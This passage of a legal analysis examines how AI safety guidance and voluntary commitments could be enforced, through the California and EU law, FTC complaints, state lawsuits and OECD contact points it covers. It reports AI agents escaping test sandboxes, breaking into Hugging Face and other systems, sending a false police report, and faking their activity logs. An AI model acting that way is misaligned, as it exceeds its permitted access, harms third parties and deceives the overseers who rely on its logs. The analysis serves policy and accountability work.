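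It opens with a belief that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds trust. Because this is an opinion, a claimant could call it false only by showing that a signatory didn't hold it. It then sets out the four layers of controls, followed by some remarks about the future.

| Passage | What an outsider could in principle prove false | What is too vague |
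|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: "robust internal controls" to monitor models during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack other systems | That the company has such controls at all | How good controls must be to count as "robust" |
| Layer 2: an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | That the team exists | How much power the team needs, and how quickly the company must fix a problem |
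| Layer 3: an independent external auditor or evaluator | That the company has engaged one to assess its controls | Who counts as independent, and what the auditor must test |
| Layer 4: an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them | That the board has chosen a committee and that it gets the reports | What the committee must do if the company resists |
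| Regular meetings between the companies on standards | That the companies meet | How often, and how strict the standards must be |
| A remark that it "may make sense to codify these steps" | Nothing | All of it |

Layer 1 comes closest to the clinic example. Its controls are meant to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This more naturally describes the purpose of the controls, and a company can have controls for that purpose even if they sometimes fail. If it instead guarantees a result, one escaped agent is enough to breach it. A claimant would have a better case against a developer that had no controls on its agents' internet access.

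The verbs matter even more, because the four layers are only something "we believe each company should implement". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that "believe" and "should" make the promises impossible to falsify, and observes that "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings. Its author previously worked on agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments. The law requires those agreements to have terms that officials can verify and enforce.

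That reading gives too little weight to the last sentence, where the signatories called the controls and audits critical and wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "Committed" describes what these six companies had decided to do, whereas "should" gives a view about what companies ought to do. A company that signed in September after its managers had already decided against hiring an auditor would have made a false statement about its own intentions. Proving that would take internal emails or budgets, and the Accord has no deadlines that might make a failure obvious. The companies' December promise to hire auditors by the end of the year is easier to test, because a court can check whether each company had hired one by then.

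The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more optimistic about enforcement, arguing that publishing the commitments could let the Federal Trade Commission punish companies that break them. The signatories invited the public to rely on what they wrote. The Accord describes the layers as giving customers and the public confidence in the technology. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed" to the controls and that this should give people more confidence, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These statements would make it awkward for a signatory to argue in court that nobody should have taken the document seriously.

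Nobody can sue for breach of the Accord, because the companies received nothing in exchange for their promises and the text creates no legal duties. A deception claim can succeed without a breach, but it requires a false statement. A company that did nothing would be vulnerable to such a claim, while one that appointed a lenient auditor and an inattentive committee would probably be safe. The companies never promised to publish the audits, as The National Law Review points out, so an outsider might not learn which kind of company it was dealing with.

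The Accord may help the clinic more in its negligence claim, where reliance on a promise does not matter. Cato suggests that the Accord's practices could become an industry standard that courts recognise.

EU law has an explicit test for this problem in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, under which a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it has told them it is bound by. The commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified" rather than aspirational. It must also be likely to affect a consumer's decision about a purchase. The promise to appoint a board committee could meet the first requirement, but "robust" would fail it. The clinic could not use the directive because it is not a consumer.

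### The three branches of California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law allows suits over "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Each is a separate ground for suing, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to use any of them.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. But the California Supreme Court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that the person bringing the claim must have relied on the deception. Other members of a class action need not prove their own reliance, and someone exposed to a long advertising campaign need not identify the exact advertisement they relied on. The ruling helps subscribers who saw a developer repeat a safety claim for years, but it does not help the clinic.

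Reddit, the social media company, has used this branch to sue over a developer's claim to respect a voluntary standard. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. According to Mondaq's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, Reddit alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour these files while ignoring Reddit's and copying its users' posts to train Claude. *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit* (Berg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a San Francisco judge largely rejected Anthropic's attempt to have the case dismissed. The unfair-competition claim survived, though the argument was mostly about whether federal copyright law displaced Reddit's state claims. The National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) notes that the judge has not decided whether Anthropic is liable. Reddit also has contract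 terms to rely on and says Anthropic copied from its own site, so it is much less of an outsider than the clinic.

Under the "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff can treat a violation of another law as unfair competition, even if that law gives private parties no right to sue. In Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute gave private parties no right to sue. In Rose v. Bank of America (2013), it let customers sue over alleged violations of a federal law on disclosing bank fees, although Congress had repealed the private right of action in that law.

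A plaintiff cannot borrow a law if the legislature has actually barred private claims of that kind, or sue over conduct that the legislature has expressly permitted. But the California Supreme Court explained in Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999) that a legislature does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it.

California's 2025 frontier AI statute would be an attractive law to borrow because it prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can collect the statute's penalties. A developer would argue that this excludes private plaintiffs altogether, while a plaintiff could answer that the restriction covers penalties and not the injunction it seeks. Stop Youth Addiction favours the plaintiff, but no appellate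 court appears to have ruled on the point. A false claim about isolating tests would also have to concern risks on the enormous scale the statute addresses.

Guidance is not a law, so a plaintiff cannot base a claim under the "unlawful" branch on a breach of it. The "unfair" branch is more flexible, but California's appeal courts disagree about what it means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, and guidance could show that a safer practice was available. Some ask whether consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided. Others require the practice to violate a public policy tied to a specific constitutional, statutory or regulatory provision. Under that last test, an agency's advice or a promise made at the White House is not enough by itself, but a policy the legislature has written into a statute may be.

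The problem for the clinic is that even a win would bring only an injunction, which would add little if the developer has already fixed its settings. The clinic might base its claim on California's law against unauthorised computer access, but that law requires knowing access, and the developer would say that it didn't know.

### The nonprofits' attempt to freeze frontier development

Four nonprofits have brought a far more ambitious suit under the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. They make a single claim under the statute, arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Nagle's Just Security post *Just the Docs*.

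*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a complaint based on the "unlawful" and "unfair" branches. The complaint doesn't depend on any broken promise. The plaintiffs mostly quote the companies' warnings, whereas a deception claim would quote their reassurances.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the plaintiffs allege OpenAI took days to notice. They add that AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, entered an Australian health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall protecting Georgia's vote counts. They then quote Anthropic's statement to investors that week that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to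 cover.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Three involve releasing advanced systems that carry catastrophic risks, break into other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The other two are recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

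According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the plaintiffs also argue that the companies have violated California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI development, preventing businesses from creating public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. This is a sensible use of the "unfair" branch, because a company can offend a statute's policy without breaking any of its specific rules. The difficulty is that California's frontier AI statute promotes safety mainly by requiring developers to publish and report information. It was written on the assumption that developers will keep building more capable models, whereas the plaintiffs want them to stop.

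The plaintiffs want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the most advanced one it had on the day they sued. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing AI research autonomously. They are not asking for damages.

Bot Mutiny reported that the companies had not filed a response by 13 November, and no court had ruled. The companies will probably challenge the nonprofits' standing first, because the loss the nonprofits claim is the resources they diverted from other work.

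They will also dispute the nuisance theory. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares, such as public health. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeal court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. The executives' warnings are useful evidence of similar knowledge. But lead paint was already in people's homes, while most of the harm that the nonprofits fear has not happened. Public authorities also brought the ConAgra case. The companies will say that the incidents so far justify better controls on testing but not a freeze.

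Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have strong evidence of safety problems but a considerably weaker case for this injunction, partly because they tend to assume that a model can't be controlled if it isn't fully understood. Regulators let aircraft fly and doctors prescribe drugs without being able to predict everything that might go wrong.

The companies can also ask the judge to leave the matter to legislators. California courts sometimes decline to decide an unfair-competition claim that would draw them into complicated policy, as one did in Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital (2007), a nursing-home staffing case. Freezing the frontier AI industry is a much bigger decision than setting nurse staffing levels. The order would also be hard to write because a new model may be better than the old one at some tasks and worse at others. OpenAI might add that it needs no order because, according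 to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, it announced a pause in training its most capable models after an earlier Florida court filing.

A total freeze therefore looks unlikely. A judge who accepted part of the theory could issue a narrower order, such as a ban on cybersecurity tests on machines that can reach the internet. That would give the patients' association most of what it wants.

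The clinic might do better to sue for public nuisance directly. California lets a private person sue for damages over a public nuisance if they have suffered a special injury, different in kind from the harm to the public. The break-in at the clinic's own booking system could well qualify. But the clinic would still have to show that the developer had interfered with a right of the wider community, and a single break-in may not be enough, even though it exposed 40,000 records.

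### Promises made to the government

Developers also make promises to officials, and some of these are enforceable contracts, but the clinic is not a party to any of them. American law lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give that outsider a right, and judges are especially reluctant to find that intent in government contracts. Nearly all government contracts are supposed to benefit the public in some way, so a looser rule would let almost anyone sue.

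In Martinez v. Socoma Companies (1974), jobless residents of East Los Angeles sued businesses that had taken federal money to train and employ them but had not provided the jobs. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts, because the government had meant to help the neighbourhood as a whole and the contracts provided for the companies to repay the government if they failed.

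Astra USA v. Santa Clara County (2011) creates a further obstacle. Drug companies had signed standard agreements with the federal health department that capped the prices they could charge hospitals and clinics serving poor patients. Santa Clara County, which ran some of those facilities, sued the companies for overcharging it. Although the county clearly benefited from the price caps, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. The agreements only repeated duties set out in a federal statute, which gave the county no right to sue. Letting the county enforce the same duties as a contract would have bypassed Congress's decision not to give it that right.

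Under Astra, if Congress required frontier developers to isolate their tests, gave private people no right to sue and had each developer sign a standard agreement repeating the duty, the clinic could not enforce the agreement. Astra is less of an obstacle where officials negotiate terms that no statute requires. The assurances that Anthropic gave the Commerce Department in June 2026 look more like negotiated terms of that kind. The clinic would still have to show that Anthropic and the department meant to give hacking victims a right to sue, and nothing public suggests that they did.

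English law makes such a right easier to create. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider and the parties did not intend otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. A British department buying AI services could therefore include a promise to "any organisation whose systems the supplier's agents enter without permission", and the clinic could sue on it.

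### Whistleblowers and the False Claims Act

Someone who cannot enforce a government contract may still be able to sue a contractor that lied to get paid under it. The False Claims Act makes people liable for knowingly submitting false claims for federal money, and it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and the person who sued normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

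This can make guidance enforceable. Defense Department contracts require many suppliers to follow NIST's recommendations for protecting sensitive government information on their computers. Matthew Decker, a former chief information officer at a Pennsylvania State University laboratory, alleged that the university had not followed them. The university agreed in 2024 to pay $1.25 million, without a finding of liability, and Decker received $250,000. NIST's AI framework could become enforceable in the same way if an agency wrote it into a contract.

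Making guidance a condition of payment strengthens a whistleblower's case but doesn't guarantee success. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), parents sued under the False Claims Act after their teenage daughter died following treatment at a mental health centre where many staff were unlicensed and unsupervised. A public insurance programme had paid for her care. The Supreme Court held that the broken requirement must have been material to the government's decision to pay. Both the contract's wording and officials' conduct are relevant to materiality. If officials know that a developer's tests are badly isolated and keep paying, the developer has strong evidence that the isolation requirement was not material.

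Suppose an agency pays the developer $2 million for its agent under a contract that makes isolated testing a condition of payment, and the developer falsely certifies that it complies. If a court treats the whole price as the government's loss, the developer owes $6 million plus penalties, and the whistleblower can expect between $900,000 and $1.8 million. The court might find a smaller loss if the agent worked well. None of the money compensates the clinic for the breach.

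In the clinic example, the developer has no government contract, so there is no false claim to expose. If it had one and made a false claim under it, the clinic could bring the case itself and collect the whistleblower's share, since the parents in Escobar were also outsiders. The clinic would need to know what the developer had told the agency, and it could not rely only on facts already reported in the news. An engineer who configured the tests and saw the certificate is a much more likely whistleblower, and the Act protects employees from retaliation. A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that letting private people bring these cases is unconstitutional, though several appeal courts had earlier upheld the practice. The whistleblower and the government appealed the Florida ruling.

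## Complaints to regulators and attorneys general

People who cannot sue can still complain to a public body that has the power to sue. A worried user can write to a regulator without having standing, and a patients' association can do so without identifying a future victim. But complainants do not control the case, and officials often have no duty to answer them.

Officials cannot enforce guidance by itself, so the clinic should identify a binding rule that the conduct may have broken. It should then use the guidance to explain why the conduct was careless or the developer's website was misleading. It should attach a short chronology, its access logs, its bills and the dated copy of the website, with patients' details removed.

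### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. It expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they advertise it. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. It could ask the developer in the clinic example what checks supported its claim that it isolates tests.

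A practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. The commission must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The 40,000 patients could hardly have avoided a break-in by an agent they had never heard of.

Even nonbinding guidance can help the commission show that a company had fair notice of its legal obligations. In FTC v. Wyndham (2015), hackers had broken into a hotel group's computers three times, and the company objected that nobody had told it what level of security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the objection, partly because the commission had published a nonbinding guidebook that advised against many of the practices at issue.

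In LabMD v. FTC (2018), an appeals court threw out a commission order because it was too vague to enforce. The order had required a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" data security programme after a file on 9,300 patients became available on a file-sharing network. An order requiring a developer to isolate AI tests would likewise need to specify what the developer must do, and detailed guidance could supply the wording.

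Courts have held since the 1970s that private people cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. But anyone can ask the FTC to investigate by sending a signed statement of the facts and the suspected violation. The complainant does not become a party, the FTC need not reply, and Heckler v. Chaney makes a refusal practically impossible to challenge in court. EPIC filed a complaint of this kind about OpenAI in 2024.

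The commission can demand documents and order a company to change its conduct. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company also broke a specific rule or an earlier order. Since AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), it has had much less power to recover consumers' money, so the clinic is unlikely to get money back by filing a complaint.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the investigation began in the summer. It covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and could lead to formal demands for information, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over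 Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations. No enforcement action appears to have followed by early December.

The inquiry makes this a good time for the clinic to write, because it has evidence about the kind of incident that prompted public concern. But the commission's priorities change with its leadership. In December 2025 it cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool.

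### Reporting under California's SB 53

California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

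The first prominent allegation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

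OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. When developers write their own rules, an enforcement case can depend on what the developer meant.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed, so the Midas Project cannot tell whether officials rejected its reading, are still considering it or never looked at it.

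SB 53 also lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, asks for four things:

- the date of the incident;

- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;

- a short, plain description;

- whether it involved a developer's internal use of a frontier model.

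Most complainants will fail on the second item. The National Law Review's list of qualifying events includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. An agent that exposes medical records without injuring anyone does not fit the first two. The third applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

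In August 2026 a state emergency official told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face by around 700 OpenAI agents "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The exclusion is narrower than the article suggests, because it applies only to the category on deception and only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability rather than deception, and Mission Local reported that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. A complainant could reasonably argue that faking the logs was reportable deception, but would still have to show that it increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen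 the AI law it once fought*.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). From January 2027 the office must send the legislature an annual report on incidents, but this will be anonymous (CalMatters, 2025), so a complainant may not recognise their own case in it. For the clinic, the attorney general's complaint form is a better choice.

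### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over facts very close to the clinic example. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. OpenAI allegedly admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

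The state brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and the caption does not mention SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. Unlike the clinic, the attorney general can make this argument without having relied on the promises.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants injunctions, restitution, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 escapes were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the judge counted misleading statements. In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), a California appeal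 court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

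Before suing, Bonta served OpenAI in September with an investigative subpoena, which the clinic has no power to issue. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), invited anyone who knew of similar incidents to come forward. The state now alleges that OpenAI produced little beyond public information and redacted messages. If a state government has this much trouble getting records, a clinic that requests them by letter will probably get none.

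The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the attorney general's office was still asking for relevant information when it filed the case. A clinic that OpenAI's agents had attacked would therefore have a good chance of getting a lawyer there to read its letter. A settlement might require better isolation of tests, but restitution would not cover the clinic's $600,000.

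### Florida and the eight other states

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its case, filed on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County, has ten counts against five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

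On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction much broader than those normally sought in consumer cases. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), it would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval, from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and from misrepresenting the product's safety. In the motion, the state cites statements by AI executives that they cannot slow down alone and says they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

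The first order would require one company to get outside approval that no legislature has voted to make compulsory, which is a good reason to expect the judge to be cautious. A Florida judge may also hesitate to control research in California. OpenAI's announcement three days earlier that it was pausing training of its most capable models also weakens the case for an emergency order, though the pause may not last. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

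Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. The states all allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They also allege a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

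Some of the legal grounds are specific to one state. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska, for instance, cites its own statute on the design of online services for children. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI responded that "no system is perfect" and pointed to protections such as parental controls. All eight cases are pending.

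State attorneys general can act without a frontier AI statute. If a complainant's own attorney general shows no interest, another state's might, because consumers there may face the same problem. But an attorney general represents the state rather than the complainant. In Linda R.S. v. Richard D. (1973), the US Supreme Court said that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether officials prosecute someone else. State courts are similarly reluctant to order an attorney general to sue.

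### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with EU law. The complainant must have grounds to think someone has broken the Act but need not be a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work. The Act does not give the complainant a right to a decision by any fixed date.

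A complaint to a national authority helps less with frontier models, which only the European Commission polices, through its AI Office. An authority that receives a complaint about such a model can ask the Commission to act if that would help with the authority's own work. A person can also write directly to the AI Office, but the EU AI Act gives the letter no formal status.

Article 89 gives a formal right to complain to "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model. Their complaint must identify the provider's contact point, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for alleging a breach. These companies need accurate information about the underlying model to meet their own duties, which partly explains why they have this right. Excluding a clinic that the same model has attacked is harder to justify. The clinic could ask a company that builds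 on the developer's models to complain, but few companies will want to accuse a supplier they depend on.

Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The patients' association cannot issue an alert itself, but it could send its evidence to the panel. In November 2025 the AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers.

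Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, as part of its "digital omnibus", the Commission proposed amendments mainly to delay the rules on high-risk systems and give the AI Office a larger supervisory role. The amendments did not change the August 2026 date for enforcement against general-purpose models.

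A complainant has little recourse if the Commission does nothing. In competition law, the Commission must give reasons for rejecting a formal complaint, and the complainant can challenge the rejection in court. The AI Act contains no such procedure. A downstream provider might argue for similar treatment because the Act gives it a right to complain, but a member of the public would struggle to make that argument. An EU resident whose letter goes unanswered can complain about poor administration to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but not overrule it.

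The patients have a stronger right under the EU's data protection regulation. Anyone can complain to a national data protection authority about how their personal data was handled. If the authority does not report on progress or the outcome within three months, the complainant can go to court. The Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA cases (2023) that national courts must fully review the authority's decision on a complaint. In 2024, however, it ruled that an authority need not penalise every breach. The developer may deny legal responsibility for data its agent took by accident, and the authority will also examine the clinic's security.

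### National contact points under the OECD Guidelines

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from governments to companies, come closest to a system for enforcing guidance without making it law. They have covered human rights since 2011, and a 2023 update extended their advice on checking for harm to cover the development and use of technology. Every government that adheres to the Guidelines must run a national contact point, which hears complaints that a company has not followed them.

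The complainant needs a legitimate interest in the matter and some evidence connecting the company to the problem. The contact point aims to decide within about three months whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the contact point offers mediation. If the company refuses or the talks fail, the contact point publishes a statement, usually with recommendations. It cannot award damages or force anyone to take part.

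Contact points differ in whether they will rule on a company's conduct. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, whose spyware was allegedly used against Bahraini activists. The contact point could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, because it had no power to demand the company's records, but it still found that Gamma's approach to human rights fell short of the Guidelines. The American contact point has traditionally offered mediation without ruling on whether a company breached the Guidelines, so a clinic in the United States would get less from the process.

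The complaint closest to an AI case was about an investor. In 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples complained to the Swiss contact point about the bank UBS's links to Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance camera maker accused of helping to monitor Uyghurs with facial recognition. The contact point agreed to consider part of the complaint. No contact point appears to have published a finding on a frontier developer's safety testing.

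The association could be the first to ask for one. It could cite the advice on isolation as evidence of what sensible precautions look like, without having to show that the advice is binding. A critical statement might influence investors and government buyers, but a developer that does not care about its reputation can ignore it.

| Where to complain | Who can complain | What the body can do | Must it answer? | Can the complainant challenge a refusal? |
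|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Investigate, order changes, sometimes seek money | No | Practically never |
| State attorney general | Anyone | Investigate, sue for penalties and injunctions; in California, enforce SB 53 | Generally no | Practically never |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Anyone, about a critical safety incident | Review the report and include it in anonymous annual figures | No | No clear route |
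| National authority, AI Act Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Enforce the rules on AI systems; ask the Commission to act on models | It must consider the complaint | Depends on national law |
| European Commission, AI Act Article 89 | Companies that build on the model | Demand information, restrict or withdraw a model, fine its provider | The Act sets no deadline or duty to decide | Difficult and untested |
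| EU data protection authority | People whose data is involved | Investigate, order changes, fine | Yes, with news within three months | Yes, in a national court |
| OECD national contact point | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Mediate and publish recommendations | Yes, with an initial assessment | Seldom; some countries review the procedure |

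## Ways to turn guidance into a legal duty

Guidance such as "Developers should isolate test environments" does not define a developer or isolation, and a company faces no consequences for ignoring it. To make it enforceable, a lawmaker has to define both terms and set consequences, and can choose among several legal instruments to do so. The drafts in this table are invented and ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

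| Instrument | The sentence redrafted | Who has to obey | What counts as a breach | What an update takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | "A developer shall state on its website whether it isolates its test environments." | Every developer the law covers | Silence or a false answer | Usually nothing |
| Duty to publish a framework and keep to it | "A large developer shall publish how it isolates its test environments, and shall do what it has published." | The largest developers | Departing from its own text | The developer rewrites its document |
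| Safe harbour | "A developer that isolates its test environments as the guide recommends has a defence to a claim of carelessness." | Nobody | None; the developer only loses the defence | A new edition of the guide, and sometimes a new law |
| Code as evidence | "A court may consider a failure to isolate test environments as the code recommends." | Nobody directly | None by itself | A minister or agency revises the code |
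| Incorporation by reference | "A developer shall isolate its test environments as the 2026 guide describes." | Every developer the law covers | Departing from the guide | A new law for each edition, unless the law adopts future editions |
| Agency rule | "A developer shall not test an agent on a machine that can reach the public internet." | Every developer the rule covers | One such test, even if it harms nobody | A new proposal and public comments |
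| Licence or contract condition | "The developer shall isolate every test, or lose its licence (or contract)." | Companies that need the licence or want the contract | Breaking the condition | New conditions, often only at renewal |
| EU harmonised standard | "The Commission shall presume that a provider meeting the standard complies with Article 55." | Nobody; Article 55 itself binds providers | None by itself | The standards bodies revise the text and the Commission accepts it |

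A stronger instrument can leave a victim worse off. A safe harbour, for instance, can take away a claim that the clinic already has.

### Disclosure duties and safety frameworks

A developer can comply with a disclosure law by honestly answering "no", so the law changes behaviour only if customers or investors care about the answer. The clinic was never a customer, but it would still gain a little, because the developer in that example says it isolates its tests, and a disclosure law would let officials punish that statement if it were false.

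California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The duty applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

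The framework must cover ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, but isolation of tests is not one of them. The closest subject is catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The clinic's loss is also far below the law's $1 billion threshold for property damage, which is about 1,700 times as large.

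SB 53 can still apply to a smaller incident, depending on the wording of the developer's own framework. If the developer promised there to disconnect every machine on which it tests agents, leaving one connected arguably violates the law, however small the damage. Leaving one connected is probably not a violation if the developer promised only to isolate tests "where appropriate".

A developer can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve it. The publication requirement should discourage the unannounced rewrites that Zhu found.

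SB 53 gives outside guidance even less force. A developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", which Fryc classifies as a disclosure requirement. The developer could lawfully write that it had read the government's advice on isolation and preferred its own method.

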